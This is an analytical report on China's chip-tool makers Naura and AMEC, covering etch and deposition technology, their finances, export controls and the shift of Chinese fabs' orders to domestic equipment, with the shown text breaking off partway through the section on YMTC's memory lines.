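# Naura and AMEC: China's etch and deposition toolmakers under export controls

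## What etch and deposition tools do, and how the two companies compare

Naura Technology Group (北方华创), of Beijing, and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC, 中微公司), of Shanghai, are China's leading makers of deposition and etch tools. Deposition tools add thin films to a silicon wafer, and etch tools cut patterns into those films. Both are types of wafer fab equipment (WFE), the machines that process wafers in a chip factory, or fab, before the chips are tested and packaged. American, European and Japanese companies still dominate the world market. But between 2022 and 2024 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted what Chinese fabs may buy from abroad, and Naura and AMEC have since taken a growing share of Chinese orders.

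### Building one layer

A chip is a stack of patterned films, and a fab builds it by repeating a short cycle. A deposition tool covers the whole wafer with a film, such as silicon oxide or metal. A coating machine spreads a light-sensitive liquid, photoresist, over the film and bakes it. A lithography scanner shines light through a mask, changing the resist where the light lands, and a developer washes away either the exposed or the unexposed resist. The remaining resist works as a stencil, and an etch tool removes the film wherever it is uncovered. A stripping tool takes off the leftover resist, a cleaning tool rinses the wafer, and the next film goes on. Between rounds, furnaces heat the wafer to grow oxides or repair damaged crystal, and ion implanters shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts.

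Liquid chemicals can also etch, but they eat sideways as well as down and so undercut the stencil, according to AMEC's 2025 annual report (中微公司, *2025 年年度报告*). Fabs reserve them for coarse features and for clearing residues. They etch fine features with plasma, a process the industry calls dry etch.

A plasma etch tool holds a wafer in a chamber. Pumps draw out the air, valves let in a little reactive gas, and radio-frequency power strips electrons from the gas molecules, producing a plasma of ions, electrons and reactive fragments. The fragments react with the exposed film. An electric field pulls the ions straight down, so their impacts speed up the reaction at the bottom of a hole but hardly affect its walls. The reaction turns the film into a gas, which the pumps remove. Engineers judge the result by speed, steepness of the walls, evenness across the wafer, and selectivity, which is how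 much faster the tool removes the intended film than the patterned mask on top or the layer underneath.

### Two ways to make the plasma

In capacitively coupled plasma (CCP) etch, the plasma sits between two electrodes, with the wafer on one of them. Ions reach the wafer with high energy, so CCP works well for etching hard insulating materials such as silicon oxide and silicon nitride, and for making holes and trenches with a high aspect ratio (depth divided by width), which memory chips need in large numbers.

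Inductively coupled plasma (ICP) etch uses a coil to drive the plasma instead. Its advantage is that an operator can set the number of ions and their energy independently, according to 北方华创's *2025年半年度报告* (2025), Naura's report for the first half of 2025. The plasma is dense, the gas pressure is low, and the ions can strike the wafer with little energy. ICP is therefore used for silicon, metals and other softer or thinner layers that high-energy ions would damage. A fab needs both kinds of etch tool, so a toolmaker that sells only one can't compete for a large part of the etch budget.

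### Three ways to grow a film

In physical vapour deposition (PVD), argon ions knock atoms off a solid metal target, and the atoms cross the chamber and settle on the wafer. Fabs use PVD for metal wiring and for the barrier layers that keep the metal from spreading into the surrounding material.

In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), gases react and leave a solid film. CVD produces most insulating films, including silicon oxide and silicon nitride. Low-pressure CVD (LPCVD) runs the reaction in a partial vacuum. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) also uses gases, but builds the film one atomic layer at a time. It is slow, but it coats the bottom of a deep hole almost as well as the top.

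AMEC's annual report shows why that matters with the example of tungsten plugs, which connect a chip's transistors to the wiring above them. Each plug's hole first needs a lining of titanium nitride so that the tungsten sticks and stays in place. PVD could line the holes when they were wide, but it covers the lower walls of today's narrow, deep holes too thinly, so ALD has gradually taken over. Because the choice of method depends on the hole's shape, work moves from PVD to ALD as chips shrink or grow upwards.

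Estimates of how much fabs spend on each step differ. AMEC cites the research firm Gartner as putting etch at about 22% of spending on wafer fab equipment (WFE) and deposition at about 23%. Naura, citing an unnamed authority, puts etch at 16.8% and deposition at 23.0% of spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024, or about 135 billion and 185 billion yuan worldwide. Naura's etch share may be lower because it is measured against all chip equipment, of which AMEC estimates WFE makes up about 80%. Etch would then be 21% of WFE, but deposition would be almost 29%, so this adjustment does not reconcile the two sets of figures. In both sets, the two steps together account for roughly two-fifths of spending.

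### A state-owned generalist and an etch specialist

Naura's shares formerly traded in Shenzhen under the name Sevenstar Electronics. Its largest shareholder, Beijing Sevenstar Huadian Technology Group, held 33.15% at the end of June 2026, according to 北方华创's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026), the summary of Naura's half-year report. Beijing Electronics Holding, the state-owned company that controls Sevenstar Huadian, held another 7.30% directly, bringing its combined stake to just over 40%. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the central government's chip fund, held 4.10%, its second-phase fund 0.82%, and Guoxin Investment, also state-owned, 3.15%. Together, these five holders owned about 48.5%.

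Gerald Yin (Yin Zhiyao) founded AMEC in 2004 with other veterans of American toolmakers and is still its chairman. The company's shares trade on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies.

Naura sells a wider range of products than AMEC. In the first half of 2025, its range included tools for ICP and CCP etch, PVD, CVD, ALD, electroplating and cleaning, as well as furnaces. It also sells equipment for making solar cells and batteries, and a line of electronic components that goes back to its older business. Thin-film tools brought in over 6.5 billion yuan in those six months, etch over 5 billion, furnaces and other heating tools over 1 billion, and wet cleaning over 0.5 billion. At AMEC, etch brought in 9.83 billion of the company's 12.38 billion yuan in revenue in 2025, and LPCVD 0.51 billion. 郭, 吕 and 汤 (2026) calculate these shares as 79.4% and 4.1%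 in *刻蚀与薄膜持续放量，Q1 业绩高增*, a research note from the brokerage Huatai Securities. The remaining 2 billion or so came from spare parts, service and other machines, mainly for making LEDs.

AMEC is an etch specialist in the sense that it depends heavily on etch, but Naura probably sells more etch equipment. AMEC's entire revenue in the first half of 2025 was 4.96 billion yuan, slightly less than Naura reported for etch alone. The comparison is inexact because Naura rounds its figure and includes resist strippers and tools that clean the wafer's edge in its etch range, which may inflate the total.

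Counts of installed machines are a worse guide because the two companies count different things. Naura (北方华创) reported cumulative shipments of more than 13,000 chambers, across etch, films, heating and wet processing, in its *2024年年度报告* (2025). *中微公司前三季营收首破百亿，净利暴涨超241%* (杨, 2026), a report for the news site DoNews, gives AMEC's total as more than 9,300 units on over 220 production lines at the end of September 2026. Naura's figure covers everything it has shipped, while AMEC's covers only what customers run in volume production. AMEC also counts the stands that hold the wafers rather than the chambers, so its many chambers with two stands each count twice.

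### Revenue and growth

Annual revenue is the most reliable basis for comparison because auditors have approved both companies' 2025 accounts. Naura's revenue was 39.35 billion yuan, with 93.3% from process equipment and 6.6% from components, according to its auditor's report, 大信会计师事务所's *审计报告* (2026). Naura's total was 3.2 times AMEC's. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from the companies' October reports, as carried by two business news outlets in 每日经济新闻's *北方华创：第三季度净利润同比增长5%* (2026) and 第一财经's *中微公司：前三季度净利润41.34亿元，同比增长241.31%* (2026).

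| Revenue, billion yuan | Naura | Change on a year earlier | AMEC | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 39.35 | +30.9% | 12.38 | +36.6% |
| First half of 2026 | 20.16 | +24.9% | 6.69 | +34.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 11.31 | +1.3% | 3.64 | +17.2% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 31.47 | +15.3% | 10.33 | +28.1% |

Naura's revenue grew 31.9% in 2025, measured from the 29.84 billion yuan it originally reported for 2024. Growth is slightly lower against the restated 2024 figure of 30.07 billion yuan, which includes a business Naura took in that had the same ultimate owner.

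AMEC has grown faster in every period, from a base about a third the size. Naura's revenue barely moved in the third quarter. The company said that orders were still growing, and that tight supply of certain materials had put pressure on deliveries. The quarter was also being compared with a strong third quarter of 2025, when revenue rose 38% on the year and 41% on the quarter before. A brokerage note of the time, *25Q3 收入利润同比稳健增长，平台型优势不断增强* (2025), attributed the quarterly jump mainly to when Naura booked its sales. Toolmakers' revenue is generally uneven from quarter to quarter. AMEC's doubled between the first and last quarters of 2025, then fell by a third in the first quarter of 2026. One flat quarter at Naura is therefore weak evidence that demand is slackening, though it fits the company's account of a supply problem.

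### Moving onto each other's ground

Both companies want to supply more of the tools on a fab's production line, and their product ranges increasingly overlap. Naura now lists CCP etch tools as well as ICP, which puts it in the market segment where AMEC has most of its installed etch base. At the end of 2025, AMEC had over 5,000 CCP wafer stations installed, compared with 1,800 for ICP.

AMEC has gone furthest in films. Its LPCVD sales more than tripled in 2025, though from a small base. Customers have placed repeat orders for some of its newer film tools and are testing its epitaxy tools, which grow a new crystal layer on the wafer's crystal. AMEC also has an older deposition business in metal-organic CVD, a process for making LEDs, and claims to have been the largest supplier of such tools for gallium-nitride LEDs since 2017. It set up a subsidiary to develop electron-beam tools for metrology,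 the measurement and inspection of wafers between steps. As of the 2025 annual report, most of that subsidiary's product range was still at the planning stage.

AMEC added polishing tools to its range in the first half of 2026, when it completed its purchase of a controlling stake in Hangzhou Zhonggui (Sizone in English), which makes tools for chemical mechanical polishing (CMP). The tools press the wafer against a moving pad with a chemical slurry to flatten its surface before the next layer. 郭 and colleagues describe Zhonggui as one of the few Chinese companies to have mastered high-end CMP for 12-inch wafers and brought it into volume production. AMEC presents the deal as a move from "dry" tools to "dry plus wet", since its own plasma and film machines use gases and polishing uses liquids.

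Naura already had a broad product range and has used both methods to expand it. It announced its entry into ion implantation in March 2025 and launched its first electroplating tool for 12-inch wafers, which fills the vertical connections in stacked chips with copper. Its largest recent step was taking control of Kingsemi, a Shenyang company that makes the coating and developing machines that work alongside lithography scanners, as well as cleaning tools and temporary bonders. Naura paid 3.135 billion yuan for 17.87% of the shares, which was enough to make it the controlling shareholder in June 2025. It has included Kingsemi in its accounts since the end of that month, so part of its revenue growth after mid-2025 comes from the acquisition.

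In October 2026, Naura announced a smaller deal, in which a subsidiary would pay 405 million yuan in cash for Beijing Nuohe Jianwei, a developer of hybrid bonding tools, which join chips face to face. According to *北方华创涨停* (2026), a business article on Phoenix's news site 凤凰网, the target had sales of 19 million yuan in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. With so few sales, Naura is paying for the technology rather than an established business. The seller is a fund in which Naura's investment arm holds 16.45%.

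Naura's and AMEC's product lists partly overlap. Only Naura lists PVD tools, furnaces, ion implanters and coating machines, and only AMEC lists polishing and metrology tools. Neither company offers lithography scanners.

TechNode's *China’s AMEC targets more than 100 high-end semiconductor equipment types* (2026) reports that on 1 August 2026 Yin set AMEC a target of more than 100 types of high-end tool within five years, through development and acquisitions, and a place in the industry's global first tier by 2035. AMEC counts 54 types today, 26 of them etch tools. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) adds that the 100 types should cover over 60% of high-end equipment categories by 2031, and that Yin expects annual production capacity to exceed 70 billion yuan.

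These are ambitions, and AMEC drew up the categories itself. The product target has some support. In 中微公司's *2026 年半年度业绩预告的自愿性披露公告* (2026), a preliminary notice of its half-year results, the company counted more than 20 new tools in development and said each takes two years or less to develop, down from three to five. If all of them reached the market, AMEC would have about 75 types and would still have to invent or buy the rest. Filling 70 billion yuan of capacity by 2031 would be much harder, because AMEC's revenue would have to grow by about a third every year from 2025. The company reports average growth of more than 35% a year since 2012, but revenue grew 28% in the first nine months of 2026, and the Huatai analysts, who recommend the shares, expect revenue of 26.7 billion yuan in 2028.

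## Export controls and the shift of Chinese orders to domestic tools

AMEC's growth plans depend on Chinese fabs continuing to replace foreign tools with Chinese ones. Estimates of the Chinese-made share of their equipment in 2025 range from about a fifth to about a third, up from roughly a tenth three years earlier. Export controls helped drive this shift. State money and an unpublished purchasing requirement have also moved orders to Chinese toolmakers, even for tools that foreign companies are still allowed to sell.

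### What the controls restrict

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024. The controls aim to curb China's production of advanced chips for AI and other advanced computing, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's summary of the December 2024 round. The 2022 controls targeted production of logic chips of 14 or 16 nanometres and below, flash memory (NAND) with at least 128 layers, and working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeating lines on the chip.

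BIS keeps a list of tools that need a licence for any destination in China. It added certain deposition tools in 2022 and some etch tools in 2023. But most dry etch tools are still not banned, according to *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon et al., 2026), a research note from the brokerage Bernstein.

A second rule depends on the destination. An exporter needs a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary etch tool, if the exporter knows that it will help make chips at a Chinese fab that produces advanced ones. The same tool can therefore require a licence for one fab but not for another.

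Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023. Since July of that year, Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including some etch and deposition tools. The Dutch rules took effect in September and cover certain tools for ALD and epitaxy, as well as some lithography scanners. Without these rules, Chinese fabs could have replaced restricted American tools with those of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, or ASM International, a Dutch specialist in ALD. Companies in allied countries can still supply some tools and servicing that US companies may not, according to the office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a sponsor of a bill to close the gap.

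In its December 2024 round of controls, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added eight entries to its control list and revised eight others, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The entries cover chipmaking tools, related software and technology, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over more tools made outside the United States and added 140 organisations to its Entity List.

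### The legal status of Naura and AMEC

Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to organisations on the Entity List. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added Naura Technology Group to the list on 2 December 2024, along with eight subsidiaries that carry the Naura name: two in Beijing and one each in Hefei, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Wuhan, Wuxi and Xi'an. The same rule covers Kingsemi, which Naura took over six months later, and two Beijing companies that use Naura's former name, Sevenstar.

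BIS says it listed these companies because they help to develop or produce chips for military use. Exporters need a licence to send them anything under US jurisdiction, and BIS will normally refuse it. The listing limits what Naura can buy, such as parts for its machines, but not what it can sell to Chinese fabs. BIS gave only nine of the new entries, all fabs or research centres, a stricter status that covers more foreign-made goods.

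AMEC was not among the toolmakers in that rule, but it had been on a separate Pentagon list of companies that the Pentagon believes have ties to the Chinese military and operate in the United States. That list does not impose export licence requirements. By AMEC's account (2024), the Pentagon listed the company on 14 January 2021, removed it on 3 June that year, and listed it again on 31 January 2024. AMEC then sued in a federal court in Washington, arguing that the decision was unfounded and had damaged its business. The Pentagon removed the company again on 18 December 2024. The Federal Register's *Notice of Removal of Designated Chinese Military Companies* (2024) gives no reason beyond "current information".

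AMEC is still subject to US controls. BIS restricts American parts for Chinese chipmaking tools whether or not it has listed the maker, and it bars US citizens from helping China make advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't removes China's chip toolmaker AMEC from the list* mentions this ban in connection with two resignations at AMEC. The company said both people had resigned for personal reasons and would stay on in other roles.

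### Rules and bills pending in late 2026

In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations hold at least half the shares. It suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a US-China trade deal (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The suspension now runs through 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). If the rule returns, any company that Naura buys outright will automatically fall under Naura's restrictions.

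The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in Congress, could matter more. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls with those of the United States. If they did not, the United States would restrict their toolmakers itself. As introduced in April 2026, the bill covered every facility run by five Chinese chip companies: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 5 December.

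Negotiators have softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have banned foreign companies from servicing restricted tools in China, but they would now need US permission. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that lawmakers also dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which chill the wafer to cut deep holes. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, still told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

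The bill could bring Naura and AMEC more orders, because fabs that lost foreign suppliers would have to buy more at home. But it could also threaten their supply of components. The April text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) declares that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components. Its examples of possible "chokepoints" include electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place, and the generators and matching networks that feed radio-frequency power to the plasma, all of which plasma etch tools need.

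The bill also directs officials to consider whether China already makes comparable equipment in high volume. Foreign tools with a strong Chinese rival are therefore less likely to face new controls, so the bill may reduce foreign competition least in the markets where Naura and AMEC are already strong.

### How the fabs responded

Fabs have good reasons to avoid unfamiliar toolmakers. Before using a new tool in volume production, a fab must test, or qualify, it on the exact process step, and a bad result wastes wafers and time. But toolmakers need production experience to improve, and Chinese toolmakers struggled to get it before the controls. A former Naura employee told Reuters that fabs such as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, preferred American equipment and hardly gave local companies a chance until the 2023 restrictions left them no choice. Reuters' *China reportedly mandates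 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) does not name this person, whose connection to Naura could bias the account, but the account explains why the controls could affect orders well beyond the tools they ban.

Servicing was part of the problem, because parts in a plasma tool wear out and a fab without the maker's engineers may eventually be unable to keep the machine running. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Naura had made replacement chucks for machines that the American toolmaker Lam Research could no longer service. Even if a Chinese fab can legally buy an American tool, it must now consider whether Washington will cut off support for it in a few years.

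Chinese officials have since told chipmakers seeking approval for a new or expanded plant that at least half its equipment must be Chinese-made, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Applicants must prove this with their procurement tenders, and officials usually reject those who fall short. One of the three people said the authorities prefer a much higher share and eventually want 100%.

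Beijing has not published the requirement, and the industry ministry did not answer Reuters' questions. It is also unclear whether the 50% is a share of spending or of the number of machines. Officials make exceptions when supply is short, and they relax the requirement for advanced lines because Chinese toolmakers can't yet supply all the equipment those lines need. The requirement therefore most affects fabs making older types of chip, which face the fewest export restrictions. At these fabs, Chinese companies are winning orders that American, Japanese, South Korean and European suppliers could still legally fill.

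### How much of the market has moved

The most widely quoted figure for the localization rate, the Chinese-made share of equipment in Chinese fabs, comes from the China Semiconductor Industry Association. It reported a rise from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, against a target of 30%. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) cites these numbers via two other news outlets, along with a claim that the rate for etch and deposition tools exceeds 40%. TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) reports that analysts cited by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the overall share lower, at 20–30%, up from about 10% three years earlier. Lin and colleagues at Bernstein estimate 21%.

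Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) instead measures Chinese companies' share of world sales. Its latest figures are in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026).

| Estimate by | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | Chinese-made share of equipment used in China | 25% | 35% |
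| Analysts cited by Nikkei | Chinese-made share of equipment used in China | – | 20–30% |
| Bernstein | Chinese vendors' share of China's WFE market | 16% | 21% |
| Bernstein, dry etch only | Chinese vendors' share of China's market | – | 31% |
| Bernstein, deposition only | Chinese vendors' share of China's market | – | 27% |
| CSET, etch and clean | Chinese companies' share of world sales | almost 9% | 10.2% |
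| CSET, deposition | Chinese companies' share of world sales | about 7% | 9.8% |

*Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) describes the 35% as a share of installed tools. The association probably counted only tools installed during the year, because the Chinese share of all machines in the country's fabs changes slowly. If purchases in 2025 enlarged that stock by a fifth, about 85% of the new tools would have had to be Chinese to lift the share from 25% to 35%, far above any estimate of what fabs bought. If the association counted machines rather than money, that could also explain part of the gap with Bernstein's figure, since expensive foreign lithography scanners would count for less in the total.

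Bernstein's estimate is the better guide to orders. It covers only wafer fab equipment and appears to be based on vendors' sales, since the analysts attribute some companies' lost share to delays in booking revenue. However, they recommend both Naura's and AMEC's shares to investors.

CSET's figures allow a rough check of these estimates. They are based on revenue that companies report to the research firm TechInsights and, as CSET cautioned in its first analysis in July 2025, do not show where each tool was sold. But if Chinese toolmakers sell nearly everything at home, their share of the Chinese market is their world share divided by China's share of world demand. The industry body SEMI put China's equipment spending in 2024 at $49.6 billion out of $117.1 billion worldwide, or 42%. Applied to 2025, that percentage implies that Chinese toolmakers had about 23% of the Chinese market in deposition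 and 24% in etch and clean. If China's share of world spending fell to 35%, the results would be 28% and 29%. Both sets of results are closer to Bernstein's estimates than to the industry association's 40%. The conversion is approximate because SEMI's total includes testing and packaging equipment.

Bernstein also estimates that AMEC has 47% of Chinese vendors' dry etch sales and Naura 48%. At a localization rate of 31%, each company has about 15% of China's dry etch market. If AMEC's 2025 etch sales of 9.83 billion yuan are 47% of the Chinese vendors' total, that total is about 21 billion yuan and Naura's share is about 10 billion. This is consistent with the more than 5 billion yuan in etch revenue that Naura reported for the first half of the year. However, the analysts may have used the same filings, so the match does not independently confirm their estimates.

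The gap between the two companies is much wider in deposition, where Naura has 65% of Chinese vendors' sales and AMEC has 3%, up from 1% in 2024. Naura has gained most in PVD, where its world share rose from 1% in 2019 to 10% in 2024, according to CSET. In ALD, Chinese companies together had less than 1% of the world market in 2024.

Naura rose from eighth among the world's chip equipment makers by total sales in 2022 to fifth in 2025, behind ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. AMEC came 13th. Nikkei published this ranking before the companies released their audited accounts, and estimated Naura's growth in 2025 at about 21%, well below the 31% in the later accounts.

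### How far the controls explain the shift

CSET's analysts judged in 2025 that the controls had "almost certainly" raised demand for Chinese tools. The fabs' behaviour supports this, but the market data are less clear. China's world share in etch and clean tools grew by about six percentage points between 2019 and 2024, a little over one point a year, and at a similar rate in 2025. In deposition, it gained 2.4 points in 2025, about twice the earlier yearly average. Chinese toolmakers were also growing fast before 2022, and AMEC's growth in 2025 was hardly faster than the average it reports since 2012.

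Foreign toolmakers' sales suggest that the controls did not simply move orders from American to Chinese companies. Between 2018 and 2024, during a boom in fab construction, revenue from China grew on average by 12% a year at Applied Materials, 15% at Lam Research and 25% at Tokyo Electron, by Bernstein's figures. Lin and colleagues attribute Tokyo Electron's faster growth to fabs caring more at the time about avoiding American suppliers than about buying from Chinese ones. In 2025, however, Lam's revenue from China rose 36%, while Applied Materials' fell 12% and Tokyo Electron's fell 20%.

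The analysts' explanation is that most of the additional demand in 2025 came from advanced logic, where Lam has a larger share, and that most dry etch tools are still legal to sell. But the rule on destinations should stop Lam from supplying any fab known to make advanced chips. Senator Ricketts' office argues that Chinese companies get around such restrictions through subsidiaries and front companies. Bernstein's totals do not show which fabs bought the tools, so they can't show whether this explains Lam's sales. They do suggest that fabs still want American etch tools when they can get them.

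The building boom raised everyone's sales, but it could not by itself have raised the Chinese share from 16% to 21%. That increase means Chinese vendors' sales grew about 31% relative to the market. Naura's revenue grew 31% in the same year, and AMEC's grew 37%. If Bernstein is right, almost all of their growth in 2025 could have come from taking a larger share of orders.

State support is harder to separate from the controls. The government's chip fund was investing in both companies before 2022, and it opened a third phase in 2024 with 344 billion yuan. Officials are also preparing subsidies of up to 500 billion yuan for chip manufacturing, according to unnamed sources cited by TrendForce. Beijing wanted a domestic equipment industry long before the controls, but they made the policy more urgent and gave fabs their own reason to follow it. At fabs making older chips, the 50% demand now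 probably matters more than the export rules, since these fabs can still buy foreign tools. On advanced lines, the export rules are strictest and officials relax the demand, so Chinese toolmakers have to win orders mainly by replacing tools that fabs can't buy or can't rely on.

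## Supplying SMIC's logic lines and YMTC's memory lines

Chinese toolmakers replace foreign ones one process step at a time, because a fab approves each tool separately for each step in making a chip. The most closely watched fabs belong to SMIC, which makes processors and other logic chips for its customers, and to Wuhan-based Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory. Neither company publishes a list of its tools, and Naura and AMEC don't name customers when they report progress. Anonymous sources have identified the fabs but given few numbers.

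### How a tool gets onto a production line

AMEC's annual report divides development into a feasibility study, an alpha stage, a beta stage and volume production. The alpha machine stays in the toolmaker's laboratory, where it processes sample wafers for customers to measure. If they like the results, the toolmaker ships a beta machine to the fab, whose engineers try it on one process step. They check whether the machine sheds particles, whether its results drift, and how many wafers it can process under constant use. On an advanced line this takes 18 to 24 months from installation, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* (2026).

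A machine that a fab approves for a process step may win repeat orders. The fab may also make it the baseline tool, the one its standard recipe for that step runs on. A competitor must then match its results, which protects the company whose machine was approved first. The same machine needs separate approval for each step.

A faulty tool can ruin wafers that have already been through hundreds of other steps, so fabs rarely tried Chinese tools before the export controls. In May 2026, Richard Chang, who founded SMIC and left it in 2009, appeared on state television with AMEC's chairman, Gerald Yin, to ask fabs to give Chinese tools more time on production lines. Chang suggested starting with batches of up to 100 wafers to limit the damage from a failure. Yin said that Chinese customers still chose foreign tools out of habit, and that even the largest toolmakers' new systems need two to three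 years of tuning at leading fabs. Yin has a commercial interest in the appeal, but it suggests that fabs were not yet giving Chinese tools all the trial time they needed.

AMEC's annual report lists how far its tools had got by the end of 2025:

| AMEC tool | Use | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| CCP etch | Logic below 7 nm | Several beta machines have passed customers' tests |
| ICP etch | Logic at 5 to 3 nm | Baseline tool for some steps, on trial for others |
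| ALD of metal films | Transistor gates in advanced logic | Passed some customers' tests, on trial with others |
| Tungsten deposition | Contacts in advanced logic | Repeat orders |
| ICP etch | Flash memory and DRAM | Baseline tool for some steps, on trial for others |
| Tungsten deposition | Flash memory and DRAM | Repeat orders for volume production |
| ALD of titanium nitride | Lining for tungsten in memory | Passed tests on sample wafers |

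AMEC describes its customers only as "leading", "key" or "advanced". Its largest customer accounted for 40% of revenue in 2025, and its top five for 75%. Memory makers placed about 67% of new orders in the first half of that year, according to *高深宽比刻蚀设备量产规模持续扩大* (姚 and 胡, 2025), a note from Industrial Securities, which is a market maker for AMEC's shares. YMTC and the DRAM maker CXMT are by far the largest Chinese memory companies, so AMEC's biggest customer is probably one of them, though the annual report gives no way to tell which.

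### SMIC: finer lines without the newest scanners

Names such as "28 nm" and "7 nm" are labels for generations of logic chips and no longer measure any particular part of them. The lines on the chips still get finer with each generation, and the best machines for printing them are extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. ASML, the only maker of EUV scanners, can't sell them to China, so SMIC has to use older scanners with 193 nm light. The distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next is called the pitch. In a single exposure, even the best of the older scanners can't print a pitch much below about 80 nm, while the densest lines on a 7 nm-class chip have a pitch of about 40 nm or less.

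Fabs close the gap with multiple patterning, which uses deposition and etch to make lines that the scanner can't. One common sequence halves the pitch from 80 to 40 nm:

1. The scanner prints resist lines 40 nm wide with 40 nm gaps. An etch tool trims them to 20 nm and copies them into the layer below, leaving ridges 20 nm wide with 60 nm gaps.
2. An ALD tool coats the ridges with a 20 nm film, which covers their tops, both of their walls and the floor between them. The gaps shrink from 60 to 20 nm.
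3. An etch tool fires ions straight down and removes 20 nm of film. This clears the tops and the floor, but the film on the walls survives because it is much taller than 20 nm.
4. Another etch removes the ridges and leaves the wall films standing. These are 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. A last etch cuts this pattern into the material underneath.

The fab uses the scanner once, but it needs an extra film and four etches instead of one. Repeating the sequence would bring the pitch down to 20 nm. The thickness of the film sets the width of the finished lines, so an uneven film produces uneven lines. Without EUV, SMIC therefore needs more etch and deposition tools, and they must be very precise. AMEC says that most logic production at 14 nm and below uses multiple patterning.

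The most specific claim about SMIC's 28 nm lines comes from TrendForce, which reports, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, that Naura's furnaces make up more than 60% of the equipment. Bits&Chips' *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* repeats the figure. Furnaces are a small part of any fab's equipment, so the figure probably means that Naura supplied more than 60% of the furnaces.

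The evidence for finer chips comes from two unnamed people, who told Reuters in December 2025 that SMIC was testing Naura's etch tools on a 7 nm line. Naura's etch tools had recently entered use at 14 nm, apparently also at SMIC, though Reuters did not name the fab. One of the two people said the government's 50% requirement had sped up Naura's progress. Neither said which steps the tools performed, and Reuters called the 7 nm trial an early-stage milestone. If the trial began in the second half of 2025 and takes the usual 18 to 24 months, the tools will not qualify before 2027.

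AMEC claims that SMIC has bought at least 800 of its tools, a number that Chang repeated on television. AMEC normally counts wafer stations, and it had installed about 6,800 etch stations by the end of 2025. If the 800 are stations, SMIC has about 12% of the total, but if they are complete machines, each with several stations, its share could be several times larger. It is also unclear from the claim which generations of chip the tools help to make.

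SMIC is the most likely customer for AMEC's most advanced logic tools, but AMEC says it has also sold CCP tools in volume to 3 nm lines abroad. The industry usually takes this to mean Taiwan's TSMC, which has not publicly confirmed the extent of AMEC's role. These foreign sales must be small, because AMEC earned 97% of its 2025 revenue in mainland China and less than 2% in Taiwan.

SMIC's chips are better documented than its tools. The research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found a processor that SMIC had made with an improved version of its earlier process, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). TechInsights called this China's most advanced domestic chipmaking to date. The finding confirms that SMIC can keep shrinking its chips without EUV, but a finished chip doesn't show who made the etch tools. SMIC's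 yield, the share of chips that work, fell in 2025 because of problems maintaining and validating tools, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of its foreign machines reportedly stand idle for lack of parts and service. That gives SMIC a strong reason to qualify Chinese replacements, even if they perform less well at first.

### YMTC: deep holes and tungsten

Flash makers once increased capacity by shrinking each memory cell, as logic makers do with transistors. They now stack the cells in layers, and chips with more than 200 layers are in volume production. Adding layers doesn't require a better lithography scanner, so the hardest work has moved from lithography, where Chinese toolmakers are weakest, to etch and deposition.

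A fab starts by depositing hundreds of alternating films of silicon oxide and silicon nitride. An etch tool then cuts narrow holes down through the stack, and the fab lines them with films that store charge and a thin layer of silicon. A memory cell forms wherever a layer of the stack meets a hole. Next, an etch tool cuts long trenches through the stack so that chemicals can reach the nitride and dissolve it. Tungsten fills the space the nitride leaves, forming the word lines, the wires that select which cells to read. Tungsten-filled holes at the edge of the stack connect each word line to its control circuits.

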